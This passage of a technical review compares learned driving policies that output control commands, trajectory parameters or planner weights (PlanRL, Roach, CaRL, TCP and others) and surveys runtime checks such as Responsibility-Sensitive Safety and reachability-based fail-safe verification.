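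The change per step is also limited, so a weight cannot jump from one extreme to the other. If a weight started at 1, had a maximum of 2 and could rise by at most 0.1 per step, it would need at least ten steps, or one second, to reach its maximum.

Besides the traffic, the policy observes the share of the planner's candidate trajectories that are feasible, the average and spread of their costs, and the collision probabilities of the outermost candidates on each side. If the candidates on the left are becoming riskier than those on the right, the policy can react before the planner's chosen trajectory becomes dangerous. The reward favours reaching the goal and penalises collisions, risk and large departures from the default weights. The researchers had to balance these terms carefully, because a policy rewarded too strongly for low risk may stop the car.

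All the training scenes were T-junctions, where the car has to deal with crossing and oncoming traffic. Across 547 scenarios, the planner with the learned policy had no collisions and always reached the goal, though it was late once. The researchers also ran the unmodified planner with six fixed settings of the collision-probability weight. It collided 104 times at the lowest setting (an 81% success rate) and 37 times at the best (93%). Raising the weight beyond the best setting increased collisions to 44, which the researchers suggest happened because an overcautious car gets hit from behind.

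In one left turn, the unmodified planner cut the corner and hit an oncoming car after 7.4 seconds. When the learned policy set the planner's weights, it increased the weight on collision probability as the other car approached, and the planner braked early enough to let the car pass. In a separate test on 64 scenarios, the calculated risk to the autonomous vehicle itself fell to about a third.

Part of the gain came from slower driving, as the average speed fell from 6.8 to 6.0 m/s. The comparison also favours the policy because it could change several weights from moment to moment, while the researchers varied only one weight of the unmodified planner and held it fixed during each run. The policy had also probably trained on many of the 547 scenarios, since the researchers write that it avoided collisions "even in previously unseen test scenarios". They had set aside 10% of their data for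 testing. If that was about 55 of the 547 scenarios, the best fixed setting would be expected to collide in roughly four of them and the policy in none, which is encouraging but weak evidence.

Performance at T-junctions also does not show how the policy would behave on a motorway. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* (2026), a survey, identifies this dependence on whether learned values suit unfamiliar scenes as the main limit of methods that learn planner parameters.

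Later work keeps this idea but varies what sets the parameters. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via MPC Solver-Gradient Guidance for Weights-varying MPC* (2026) trains a policy to set the weights of a predictive controller. Training uses both the reward and the solver's calculation of how its solution would shift if each weight changed slightly. In *APPLV* (2026), a vision-language model with about three billion weights uses an image of a robot's surroundings to set the parameters of a conventional navigation planner. *PlannerForge* (2026) uses a language model to edit Frenetix's weights on written request, for testing before any drive. In one check of 191 edited configurations, 155 produced a run that reached the goal or lasted to the time limit. PlannerForge's new weights are in a text file that an engineer can compare with the old one before the planner starts.

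### Reading an end state and reading a weight

Suppose a car passes a parked van and a log records the learned policy's output. If the policy sets an end state, the entry might be "1.9 m left of the lane centre, at 8 m/s, in four seconds". Before running any code, an engineer can compare this with the space needed to pass the van. If the policy sets weights, the entry might be "collision-probability weight up by 20%". The engineer can see from this that the planner penalised collision probability more heavily, but not where the car would go.

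In the lane change worked out in the previous section, the weights can change without affecting the car's motion. With the jerk weight fixed, every time weight between about 0.6 and 2.8 produces the same four-second lane change. Doubling the time weight from 1 to 2 therefore has no effect, but raising it to 3 shortens the lane change to three seconds. Doubling all the weights together also has no effect, because only their ratios matter. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever a weight changed would often raise false alarms.

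After the planner has run, however, a weight-setting system leaves a better record of how the trajectory was chosen. Trauth and colleagues' planner scores around 800 trajectories at each step, and an engineer who saves them can see which ones the planner rejected and which came second. The engineer can also restore the default weights and repeat the selection on the same trajectories. The network affected the decision only if the planner now picks a different trajectory, in which case comparing the two sets of costs shows which change in weights was responsible. It is still as hard to explain why the network changed those weights as it is to explain any other network output.

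An end-state policy produces one trajectory without comparing it to alternatives, so there is no record of why it chose four seconds over three. Mirchevska and colleagues' method trains extra networks, called critics, to estimate the total future reward of any end state, and an engineer could use them to score the three-second version. But they would return a single learned estimate, with no separate values for jerk, time or risk. Ögretmen and colleagues' safety layer does generate alternatives, but only after the policy's trajectory has failed, and it ranks them by how closely they resemble the failed one. A designer who wants a full comparison every time has to restore the candidate search, which takes more computation.

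End states also need careful reading, because a policy that replans often may never reach them. Unlike the 2010 planner, a learned policy isn't guaranteed to continue its previous plan when nothing has changed. It may choose a lane change, drive one second of it and then choose something else. The racing policy's feint, in which the car swerves left and then passes on the right, is an extreme case. During the swerve, the logged end state is on the left, which is accurate for the next 2.5 seconds but doesn't show the purpose of the manoeuvre.

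To avoid a related problem, Ögretmen and colleagues fixed each trajectory's final acceleration along the track at zero. They write that if the policy could also choose this value, it would end every trajectory with braking, because that permits harder acceleration at the start. The car would replan before the braking began. People can read a parameter as the car's planned behavior only if the policy gains nothing by choosing a final state that the car will not reach.

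A compact output can still be hard for a person to read. The planner in *Frequency-Domain Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving in Highly Dynamic Scenarios* (2026) outputs coefficients for a sum of cosine waves. The slow waves set the broad shape of the motion, and the fast ones add detail. This helps the network revise a whole manoeuvre at once when a pedestrian steps out. But a person can't tell what a coefficient of 0.4 on the third wave means for the vehicle's path until a program converts the full list back into motion.

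### What the ranges rule out

Limiting each output to a range makes some errors impossible. If the permitted sideways positions end at the edge of the road, even a badly trained policy cannot aim for the pavement. Zarrouki, Spanakakis and Betz (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning driven Weights-varying Model Predictive Control*, took this approach furthest. They first searched for sets of cost weights with which a controller could follow a racing line without breaking its limits on acceleration and sideways error. The policy can choose only from these sets, some of which suit straights and others curves. Even an untrained policy drove the track well. The search held each set fixed for a whole run, so it does not prove that every sequence of switches between sets is safe. The untrained policy's drive is some evidence that switching is safe, but only for one task without traffic.

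The protection weakens if the policy can also change the planner's limits. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments* describes methods that let the network adjust the minimum distance to obstacles and the maximum speed along with the cost weights. If the network lowers the required gap beside a parked van from 0.7 m to 0.4 m, the planner will accept trajectories it would otherwise have rejected and log them as passing the test. Changing the weights only reorders the trajectories that pass. To keep the test meaningful, engineers have to either prevent the policy from changing the margins or set a minimum that it can't go below.

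Permitted ranges can also rule out the right move. A car travelling at 15 m/s might have to shift 1.9 m sideways to avoid a door that has just opened. If the tyres can supply 8 m/s² of sideways acceleration, the standard curve can do this in about 1.2 seconds, or 18 m of road. But if an engineer has set a minimum duration of two seconds for comfort, a trajectory that ends at 1.9 m needs 30 m. The policy could get round the limit by setting an offset of 4 m and replacing it halfway through, but then its end states would no longer describe the intended manoeuvre.

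Even with generous parameter ranges, the shape of the curve limits how quickly the car can stop. A car braking from 30 m/s at a constant 8 m/s² stops in 56 m. A smooth speed curve that starts and ends with zero acceleration and peaks at 8 m/s² takes 5.6 seconds and 84 m. In the first second the car slows by only 2.5 m/s, compared with 8 m/s under full braking. Replanning shortens the stop because each new curve starts from the current braking level, but it cannot make up for the weak braking in the first second. Huang and colleagues' policy cannot command braking because it controls only the sideways target. When the vehicle ahead is slower than a set minimum, their rule selects cruising speed, so either the policy has to steer round that vehicle or the correction step has to slow the car.

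A weight-setting policy cannot produce an emergency manoeuvre that the planner does not generate, so if every candidate collides, no choice of weights will help. Trauth and colleagues report that their policy often pushed weights to the limits of their ranges, which they take as a sign that the design could be improved. Wider limits might help the policy avoid more trouble, or might let it drive in ways that nobody tested. For a monitor, a weight that stays at its maximum is a more useful signal than one that only moves, because it shows when the policy would have set the weight higher without the limit.

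## Experiments comparing control commands with trajectory outputs

Adding a planner after a learned policy can make the policy's next move easier to check without improving the car's driving. Testing whether it also improves the driving would require training the same network twice, once to output control commands and once to output something a planner turns into a trajectory, with everything else unchanged. Lim and colleagues came close to this with PlanRL. They kept the network and training settings of Roach, a reinforcement-learning driver that controls steering and acceleration directly, and replaced its output.

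### From a pedal command to a one-second plan

PlanRL's policy outputs two numbers at every step of a simulator that runs ten steps a second. One is an acceleration along the road, between −3.2 and 3.5 m/s². The other is a target sideways offset of up to 3.5 m either side of the reference path, which is enough for a full lane change. Fixed code turns the two numbers into a trajectory that lasts one second. Along the road, the car holds the chosen acceleration *a*:

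$$s(t) = s_0 + \dot s_0\,t + \tfrac{1}{2}a\,t^2$$

A quintic polynomial describes the car's sideways movement from its current state to the target offset. A feasibility check shortens movements it classes as too abrupt, and a simple tracking controller converts the trajectory into steering and pedal commands.

Roach has to learn which steering angle suits each bend at each speed. In PlanRL, an offset of zero means "follow the route" on every road, and fixed code computes the steering. Lim and colleagues expected PlanRL to drive better mainly for this reason. They also wanted a driver that could teach other networks. Most recent camera-based systems output trajectories, so a teacher that outputs only pedal and steering values is a poor match for them.

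The researchers trained both drivers in six simulated towns for up to 10 million steps. They tested the drivers on 76 routes from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public benchmark, and on 25 routes in each of two small towns with dense traffic. A run was successful if the driver finished the route without colliding or getting stuck.

| Driver | Leaderboard routes | Dense traffic, Town 1 | Dense traffic, Town 2 |
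|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | 59 ± 3% | 73 ± 6% | 65 ± 5% |
| PlanRL without the feasibility check | 61 ± 2% | 85 ± 5% | 76 ± 4% |
| PlanRL | 67 ± 3% | 92 ± 8% | 80 ± 4% |
| Roach with an emergency-brake rule | 68 ± 3% | 88 ± 4% | 77 ± 2% |
| PlanRL with the same rule | 70 ± 1% | 95 ± 6% | 84 ± 7% |
| Autopilot (hand-written rules) | 61 ± 14% | 91 ± 6% | 79 ± 6% |

The spreads are standard deviations over three random seeds. The driving score is the share of the route completed multiplied by penalties for offences. It rose from 75 to 80 on the Leaderboard routes, and from 84 to 95 and from 80 to 88 in the two towns. Each town has 25 routes, so one route is worth 4 percentage points of success, and PlanRL's lead is about five routes in one town and four in the other.

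In the two towns, most of the gain came without the feasibility check. The check added four points in Town 2, which is no larger than the spread. On the Leaderboard routes, it supplied six of the eight points gained. Planning and tracking add 1.7 milliseconds to the 4.9 that Roach takes for each decision, so computing time is not a reason to reject the design.

### What else could explain the gain

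On the Leaderboard routes, PlanRL and Roach both hit other vehicles 0.31 times per kilometre. PlanRL got stuck less often than Roach (0.04 times per kilometre compared with 0.12) and completed more of the average route (99% compared with 96%). In the dense towns, PlanRL hit other vehicles less often than Roach (0.09 times per kilometre compared with 0.38, and 0.58 compared with 0.94), though the spreads were wide.

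Lim and colleagues illustrate PlanRL's advantage with a scene from Town 2 in which both drivers avoid an approaching vehicle, but only PlanRL returns to its route, while Roach gets stuck. But across all the routes in that town, PlanRL got stuck slightly more often than Roach, at 0.95 times per kilometre against 0.78. The spreads are too wide for that difference to mean much, but the figures don't support treating the scene as typical.

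A difference in braking is a more serious rival explanation for PlanRL's lead. Adding an emergency-brake rule from earlier work lifts Roach's success rate to 68% on the Leaderboard routes, a point above PlanRL without the rule. When both drivers have the rule, PlanRL's lead shrinks from 8, 19 and 15 points to 2, 7 and 7. On the Leaderboard routes, the rule also cut PlanRL's vehicle collisions from 0.31 to 0.14 per kilometre, just as it did for Roach, but PlanRL's success rate hardly rose because the more cautious car got stuck more often. Lim and colleagues conclude from the rule's small effect on success that PlanRL already brakes well enough, but the drop in collisions suggests that it doesn't.

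PlanRL's action range may partly explain its collisions. Its reward encourages a top speed of 6 m/s, and from that speed a car needs 5.6 m to stop if it brakes at 3.2 m/s², compared with 2.3 m at 8 m/s². But Roach can brake as hard as the simulated car allows, and it collided just as often.

This comparison may also understate Roach's performance. Zhang and colleagues, who built Roach, reported success rates of 72% on the Leaderboard routes and 91% and 83% in the two dense towns, which are about as good as PlanRL's. Lim and colleagues retrained Roach and got results 13 to 18 points lower, but they tested on a slightly older version of the simulator, which could have made the routes harder for every planner.

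Comparing Roach with the Autopilot helps separate the two explanations, because the Autopilot follows hand-written rules and needs no training. In the dense towns, the Autopilot's success rate was only 4 points lower in the newer paper, while Roach's was 18 points lower, so the change of simulator probably doesn't explain Roach's loss there. On the Leaderboard routes, both drivers lost 13 or 14 points, which fits a change in test conditions. Zhang and colleagues had also picked the best policy from several training runs, so their published figures may overstate Roach's usual performance.

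The same method can score very differently from one training run to the next. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained Roach five times in *CaRL* and tested it on a harder set of CARLA routes. Its driving score averaged 22, with a standard deviation of 14 between training runs. Lim and colleagues do not specify whether their three seeds were separate training runs or repeated drives by one trained policy. If they were repeated drives, the spreads in the table do not include variation between training runs.

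Both policies are rewarded for keeping to a desired speed and penalised for distance from the route's centre line, pointing the wrong way, abrupt steering and failures, with the same weights. But the reward is easier to earn with PlanRL's output, because it directly sets the distance from the centre line, which is penalised at half a point per metre.

Roach and PlanRL receive slightly different inputs. Roach's overhead map shows the route as a broad band, while PlanRL's shows it as a line. Lim and colleagues found that the line works better but report no result for Roach trained with it, so the line may account for some of the gain. PlanRL's planner also receives the route as exact coordinates, while Roach's network gets it only from an image in which each pixel covers 20 cm. Both drivers get the exact positions of other road users from the simulator, so neither result shows how the design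 would perform with a real car's perception errors.

### How far control commands can go

Jaeger and colleagues kept Roach's two outputs, steering and acceleration, and changed how the policy learned. Training settings that researchers commonly use for Atari video games raised the average driving score from 22 to 33. Then the team replaced the reward with

$$r_t = RC_t \prod_i p_{i,t} - T$$

Here *RC* is the percentage of the route completed in the current step. Each factor *p* is 1, or lower if the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A serious offence ends the run, and *T* deducts one more point if the offence was a collision or running a red light.

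With 256 samples per training update, the policy trained on the new reward scored 21 and the one trained on Roach's reward scored 34. With 1,024 samples, the new reward's policy scored 38, while the Roach reward's policy fell to 2 because it had begun to accelerate but had not yet learned to steer. The new reward, which is simpler, let the team use much larger updates and train on 300 million samples instead of 10 million. The finished policy, called CaRL, scored 64.

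The routes differed from those in the PlanRL study, so the scores cannot be compared directly. Still, a policy that outputs control commands gained 42 points from changes to its training alone, while PlanRL's driving score was 5 to 11 points higher than Roach's. The collapsed policy also suggests a reason for PlanRL's lead. In PlanRL, fixed code follows the road from the start of training, so the policy never has to learn to steer. That head start could help a lot after 10 million samples and little after 300 million. Neither paper tests a trajectory policy with the larger number of samples.

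Lim and colleagues ran CaRL's released policy on their own routes, and it succeeded on 39% of the Leaderboard routes and on 48% and 15% in the dense towns. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because CaRL was trained with a different car model and simulator version. The result is better evidence of how much a control-command policy depends on its vehicle than of how well CaRL drives.

Even a small change to the list of available commands can affect how fast a policy learns. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) gave one policy a choice of 11 steering values and let another only adjust the current steering by up to 0.2, on a scale where full lock is 1. The second policy began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as the first, and ended with a similar success rate. Neither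 policy had a planner, so some of PlanRL's advantage could likewise come from having an output that is easier to explore, rather than from using a trajectory.

### The feasibility check on paper

PlanRL's formulas are explicit, so a reader can test its feasibility check without a simulator. The figures that follow are the author's arithmetic. A car is on the reference path with no sideways motion, and the policy asks for an offset of 3.5 m. A one-second quintic that ends there at rest would need a peak sideways acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity. The check therefore computes how far the car could move in the planning time *T* at a limit of 3 m/s²:

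$$\Delta d_{\max} = \dot d_0\,T + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3\cdot T^2 = 1.5\ \text{m}$$

It cuts the target to 1.5 m and sets the sideways speed at the end to 3 m/s and the acceleration to 3 m/s². A car that accelerated at exactly 3 m/s² for the whole second would finish in that state. But the planned curve starts with no acceleration. To reach 3 m/s in one second, its acceleration must average 3 m/s², so a curve that starts below the limit has to exceed it later. The quintic is

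$$d(t) = 4.5\,t^3 - 4.5\,t^4 + 1.5\,t^5$$

and its acceleration peaks at 4.1 m/s² after about 0.36 seconds.

The car would probably never drive that part, because the planner starts again after a tenth of a second, when the acceleration has reached 2.2 m/s². If the policy keeps outputting the same offset, the car follows perfectly, and the check keeps shortening the movement, each new plan brings the acceleration closer to 3 m/s² without passing it.

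Smaller requests cause more trouble. The check intervenes only when the car could not reach the target at the acceleration limit, so it leaves a request for 1.5 m unchanged. But the planned curve must also end the car's sideways motion within the same second, which takes a peak acceleration of 8.7 m/s², first one way and then the other. Replanning gives less protection here because the planned acceleration reaches 6.5 m/s² within the first tenth of a second. If the car starts with no sideways motion, only requests of up to about 0.5 m stay within the limit. The check therefore restricts how far the car moves but does little to limit its sideways acceleration. Lim and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it ensures physically feasible paths.

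The trained policy may seldom make such requests. The ablation also shows that the check helps, perhaps because it removes the most extreme ones. Longitudinal acceleration can also switch from 3.5 to −3.2 m/s² between consecutive plans, a jerk of 67 m/s³ over a tenth of a second. The paper reports no measure of comfort.

An outsider can find these faults by calculating by hand, and an engineer could fix the sideways one by limiting the peak of the curve. No such calculation exists for Roach, whose response to a bend depends on about 1.5 million network weights. PlanRL is therefore easier to check, though Lim and colleagues do not measure this. They support their claim of better interpretability with a picture of the planned path drawn in front of the car, but did not test whether a person or a monitor could use that path to foresee a collision. The path covers one second, or about 6 m at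 PlanRL's top speed. Stopping from that speed at 3.2 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds, so the whole path can be clear when the car can no longer stop in time.

### Two outputs with different failures

Results from imitation learning are less favourable to trajectories. In *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to copy Roach's driving using a single camera. The networks had the same design except for their output layers and training loss. One produced control commands, and the other produced waypoints for two simple controllers to follow.

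| Measure | Control commands | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 32.5 ± 2.2 | 28.3 ± 3.0 |
| Collisions with vehicles, per km | 1.25 | 0.85 |
| Collisions with fixed parts of the scene, per km | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Departures from the road, per km | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Times stuck, per km | 0.41 | 0.77 |

The trajectory network crashed into fixed objects more often than the control network, and most of the difference came from crashes in turns. Multiplying each network's crash rate by the share of crashes that occurred while turning gives 0.49 per kilometre for the trajectory network and 0.02 for the control network. The rates for crashes outside turns were similar, at 0.28 and 0.21.

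Wu and colleagues attribute this to the controllers, which follow a planned path badly through a sharp turn. Zhang and colleagues had avoided waypoints for the same reason. Wu and colleagues think the control network hit more vehicles because it focuses only on the present moment and reacts late. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment does not isolate either. Giving the controllers the expert's recorded path would have shown how many of the crashes they caused.

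Overall, control commands did slightly better than trajectories in Wu and colleagues' experiment and much worse in the PlanRL study. The 4-point lead is small relative to the spreads of 2 and 3. The studies also generated trajectories from different information. PlanRL's planner starts from the exact route, whereas Wu and colleagues' network had to work out the whole path from an image and sparse navigation data.

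Their full system, TCP, produces both outputs. One branch predicts a trajectory. The other predicts a series of control commands and uses the trajectory branch to decide which parts of the image matter at each future moment. The system then averages the commands from the two branches:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{main}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{other}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.3$$

The main command comes from the control branch in turns and from the controllers that follow the trajectory elsewhere. Averaging the two commands raised the driving score from 46 to 57. The same formula gave a score of 45 when applied to the two separately trained networks, well above what either achieved alone.

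Equal weights, or weights that favoured the supposedly worse branch, did about as well as the chosen ones. Using only the supposedly better branch in each situation (α = 0) did badly. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging two imperfect estimates, whichever branch is better at turns, rather than from each output covering the other's weakness.

Averaging also weakens the link between the plan and the motion. Suppose that on a straight road the planned trajectory keeps a steady speed while the control branch outputs full braking. The car then brakes at 30%, which matches neither output. A monitor that approved the trajectory would be approving a motion that the car doesn't make. To check the actual motion, the monitor would have to work out where the averaged commands lead.

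### Rolling commands out into a path

Fixed code can do that calculation if the policy outputs commands for several future moments. Rodríguez-Vidal, Villalonga and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Waypoint–Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built such code because several recent benchmarks accept only waypoints. Their policies predict a sequence of throttle, steering and brake values, and a vehicle model computes where these would take the car. In the simpler of their two models,

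$$\dot x = v\cos\theta,\qquad \dot y = v\sin\theta,\qquad \dot\theta = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta,\qquad \dot v = a$$

where *x* and *y* give the car's position, θ is its heading, *v* its speed, δ the steering angle, *L* the wheelbase and *a* the acceleration. Eight steps of half a second produce a four-second path. During training, a loss function compares this path with the recorded one, and backpropagation carries the error through the vehicle model to the commands.

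A loss on steering angles treats every one-degree error alike, while a loss on the path depends on how far the error moves the car. By the author's calculation, a one-degree error held for a second moves a car with a 2.9 m wheelbase about 8 cm sideways at 5 m/s and 68 cm at 15 m/s, so a loss on the path penalises the error nine times as heavily at the higher speed. In a separate analysis, Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues found that errors in the rolled-out path tracked success in closed-loop driving better than errors in steering or acceleration did.

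They tested the method on two existing camera-based policies, CIL++ and MILE. On ten difficult closed-loop routes in CARLA, it raised the driving score of CIL++ from 43.6 to 62.8 with the simpler vehicle model and to 66.9 with one that makes curvature change gradually. MILE's score rose from 51.7 to 67.7 with the simpler model and to 58.6 with the other. Both policies still output control commands, but training them on the resulting path raised their scores by 7 to 23 points, more than the gap between the two outputs in Wu and colleagues' test. Wu and colleagues changed the loss along with the output, and in any such experiment it is easy to mistake an effect of the loss for an effect of the output.

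On another benchmark, NAVSIM, the team compared rolled-out commands with waypoints that the same networks produced directly.

| Policy and test | Direct waypoints | Commands, simpler model | Commands, gradual curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIL++, standard test | 84.5 | 83.3 | 82.5 |
| MILE, standard test | 83.5 | 82.7 | 82.8 |
| CIL++, harder test | 21.0 | 27.3 | 27.3 |
| MILE, harder test | 24.2 | 28.2 | 29.5 |

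Direct waypoints scored slightly higher in the standard test, where other traffic follows its recording whatever the car plans. The rolled-out commands did clearly better in the harder test, which adds traffic that responds and scenes in which the car has already strayed from the recorded path. Rodríguez-Vidal and colleagues attribute this to the vehicle model, which can produce only paths that a simplified car could drive, while a network that outputs waypoints can place them anywhere.

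These policies output four seconds of commands, so a monitoring program can compute the resulting path and measure its distance from a parked van, much as it would with a trajectory. It cannot do this with PilotNet's single steering angle. The computed path is only as accurate as the vehicle model used to produce it. This model ignores slopes, banked roads and suspension, and its errors grow towards the end of the four seconds.

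### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

A better experiment would start with PlanRL and Roach and remove the differences one at a time. Both policies would receive the route drawn as a line, brake equally hard and have the same emergency rule setting, either on or off. Researchers would tune the training settings separately for each output, with equal computing time, because settings that suit one may work badly for the other. They would record scores throughout a long training run to see whether an early advantage lasts. They would choose the final version of each policy on different routes from those used for the test.

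Two extra policies would show whether PlanRL's improvement comes from its trajectory output or its road-aligned coordinates. The first would output a correction to the steering angle chosen by a simple route follower, so it would use PlanRL's information about the road without outputting a trajectory. The second would output a trajectory in ordinary map coordinates, without that information. If the first policy matched PlanRL, the improvement would come from the road-aligned coordinates, and a manufacturer could get it without a planner. Researchers would also need to test the tracking controller in every trajectory design on paths known to be good.

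The number of training runs matters as much as the design. If the true difference in driving score is 8 points, as Lim and colleagues found in Town 2, and scores vary between runs by 14 points, as Jaeger and colleagues measured for Roach, each policy needs about 25 training runs before the difference reaches twice its standard error. Jaeger and colleagues took 32 hours to train Roach on one graphics processor, so 50 runs for two policies would take about 67 days on one processor, or about a week on ten.

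The same experiment could measure how checkable each policy's output is. At each moment, a program would record where the output implies the car will be one second later, then compare this with where the car went. The same monitor could also be run on every policy to predict collisions early enough to brake. For policies that output one command at a time, a vehicle model would have to predict the path by assuming that the command stays the same. Comparing the monitor's missed collisions and false alarms between the two kinds of policy would measure how much a planned trajectory helps it predict collisions.

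## Checking a trajectory before it is driven

Fixed code can check a planned trajectory before it reaches the tracking controller. Some checks need only facts about the car and the road. Checks that depend on what other road users will do are harder to get right.

### The vehicle and the road

In *SafetyNet* (2021), Vitelli, Chang and colleagues describe such a series of checks for a learned planner they tested in San Francisco. A network that copies human drivers proposes a trajectory. A program then checks that the trajectory is physically feasible by comparing every point with limits on acceleration, jerk, curvature and the rate of change of curvature. The engineers found the vehicle's limits by testing it and usually set the program's limits lower for comfort. The network's last layer restricts its output to trajectories that a simple model of the car can follow, but overly abrupt steering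 was still among the main reasons for rejecting a trajectory.

A car that follows a curve of radius *R* at speed *v* has a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*R*, and a trajectory fails the check if this exceeds a set limit. For example, taking a curve of 20 m radius at 15 m/s needs about 11 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can supply, so that trajectory fails. But the limit holds only for the kind of road surface on which the engineers measured it. A curve that needs 4 m/s² passes the same check on ice, where the car would slide. A badly chosen limit can let bad plans through on any surface, as happens with PlanRL's check.

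The road-boundary check compares the car's outline with the drivable area, which comes from a map or from perception. It has to allow for the car's heading, because a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide that points 10 degrees away from the lane's direction extends 1.28 m to each side of its centre. A check that allowed only for half the car's width would miss 38 cm of that. Vitelli and colleagues' network often failed this check because it cut corners when turning. If the map predates roadworks that moved the kerb, a trajectory that leaves the road can still pass.

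### Overlap with predicted traffic

To check for collisions, the program also needs a predicted path for each road user. In *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving*, Khaitan, Lin and Dolan (2020) compare the car's planned position at each moment, starting 0.1 seconds ahead, with every predicted position at the same moment, and discard any trajectory with an overlap. Matching the times lets the car cross a cyclist's path after the cyclist has gone. Vitelli and colleagues also reject plans that leave too little distance or time to the vehicle ahead. Their network needed this check around buses because it tended to treat all vehicles as similar in size.

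This kind of check can fail when the prediction is wrong, as in the earlier case of the oncoming cyclist, because the program tests the trajectory against the wrong positions.

### A following distance from worst-case braking

A rule can do without a predicted path if it assumes limits on how hard drivers brake and accelerate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed a set of such rules at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, and called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the gap a car must keep behind another. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as the rule assumes possible, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and only then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

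$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\;v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's highest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at *b_r* or harder, and the front car brakes no harder than *b_f*.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time. The rear car then brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 55.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 25 m. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 m, about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

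This figure depends heavily on the assumed braking. A gap of 22 m is enough if the rear car reliably brakes at 6 m/s², but it would have to be 65.4 m if the front car could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that such extreme caution would prevent a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must begin braking within its response time and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula allows for this sequence, so the rear car can't hit the front one as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs of this rule and of the one for cars that approach each other in the same lane. For approaching cars, the minimum gap is the sum of the two stopping distances. Two cars at 10 m/s that both brake at 4 m/s² need about 41 m. This distance matters when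 a car uses the oncoming lane to pass a parked van.

### Traffic rules that cover a stretch of time

Some traffic rules apply to a sequence of events rather than to one moment. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and timing, lets a program test them. For example, an engineer might require a car to restore its safe distance within three seconds after another vehicle cuts in:

$$\mathbf{G}\left(\text{cut-in}\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\text{safe distance}\right)$$

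**G** means "at every moment", and **F** with its bounds means "at some moment in the next three seconds". The monitor steps through the trajectory and the predicted traffic, finds each cut-in, and checks for a safe gap within three seconds. A one-second plan would often be too short to show whether the car would comply.

*Sampling-Based Trajectory Repairing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Maierhofer and Althoff, 2021) uses a monitor for motorway rules written in temporal logic, but its published tests cover only collisions. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model makes the driving decisions and fixed code checks them. The code checks compliance with traffic rules against the most likely paths of other vehicles, and checks safety against a wider range of possible behaviour.

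The hard part is writing the rules. A car programmed never to cross the centre line, with no exceptions, may stay behind the parked van indefinitely. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) survey filters for learned policies and find that most handle simpler requirements, such as keeping out of a forbidden area. They note that real driving needs more complex rules, such as waiting at a red light and then moving off safely but promptly.

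### A stopping manoeuvre in reserve

Set-based methods compute every position another road user could reach instead of predicting a single path. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) counts a plan as safe if the space the car may occupy never overlaps the space others may occupy. The method allows for sensor noise and disturbances to the car's motion, and Althoff and Dolan tried it on an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University.

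These sets grow quickly. If a cyclist is riding at 5 m/s and can speed up or slow down by 1 m/s², the cyclist's possible positions cover 1 m of road after one second and 16 m after four. Khaitan and colleagues found that a planner becomes too cautious if it avoids such sets over its whole planning horizon. Their planner uses the sets for the first half-second and an ordinary prediction after that, and it replans before the half-second is over. But a car can avoid collisions for that half-second and still end up unable to stop in time to prevent a later one.

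Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich deals with this by keeping a verified fail-safe trajectory in reserve, usually one that brings the car to a safe stop. The car starts with such a trajectory. When the planner proposes a new plan, the program checks whether the car could drive the first part and still carry out a fail-safe manoeuvre. If so, the car drives that part, and the new fail-safe trajectory replaces the old one. If not, the car can follow the fail-safe trajectory it already has. The later part of the plan doesn't need to be safe whatever happens, because the car will have checked a newer plan by then.

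The longer the fail-safe manoeuvre takes, the more plans the program rejects, because other road users have more time to reach the car's path. From 15 m/s, stopping at 8 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds, while stopping at a comfortable 2 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018), which extends the method to areas the sensors cannot see, uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

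The group also limits what it assumes other road users might do. If every oncoming driver might swerve across the road, no plan on a two-lane road would pass. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* therefore aims for "legal safety", which requires a trajectory to be safe whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The method checks an existing planner's trajectories and supplies a fallback when one fails. The group demonstrated it in critical urban traffic situations. An oncoming driver who breaks the rules can still hit a car whose trajectory passed the check, although the car would not have caused the accident. In *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment*, Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) suggest that formally verified safety could also make it simpler to determine who is liable for a crash.

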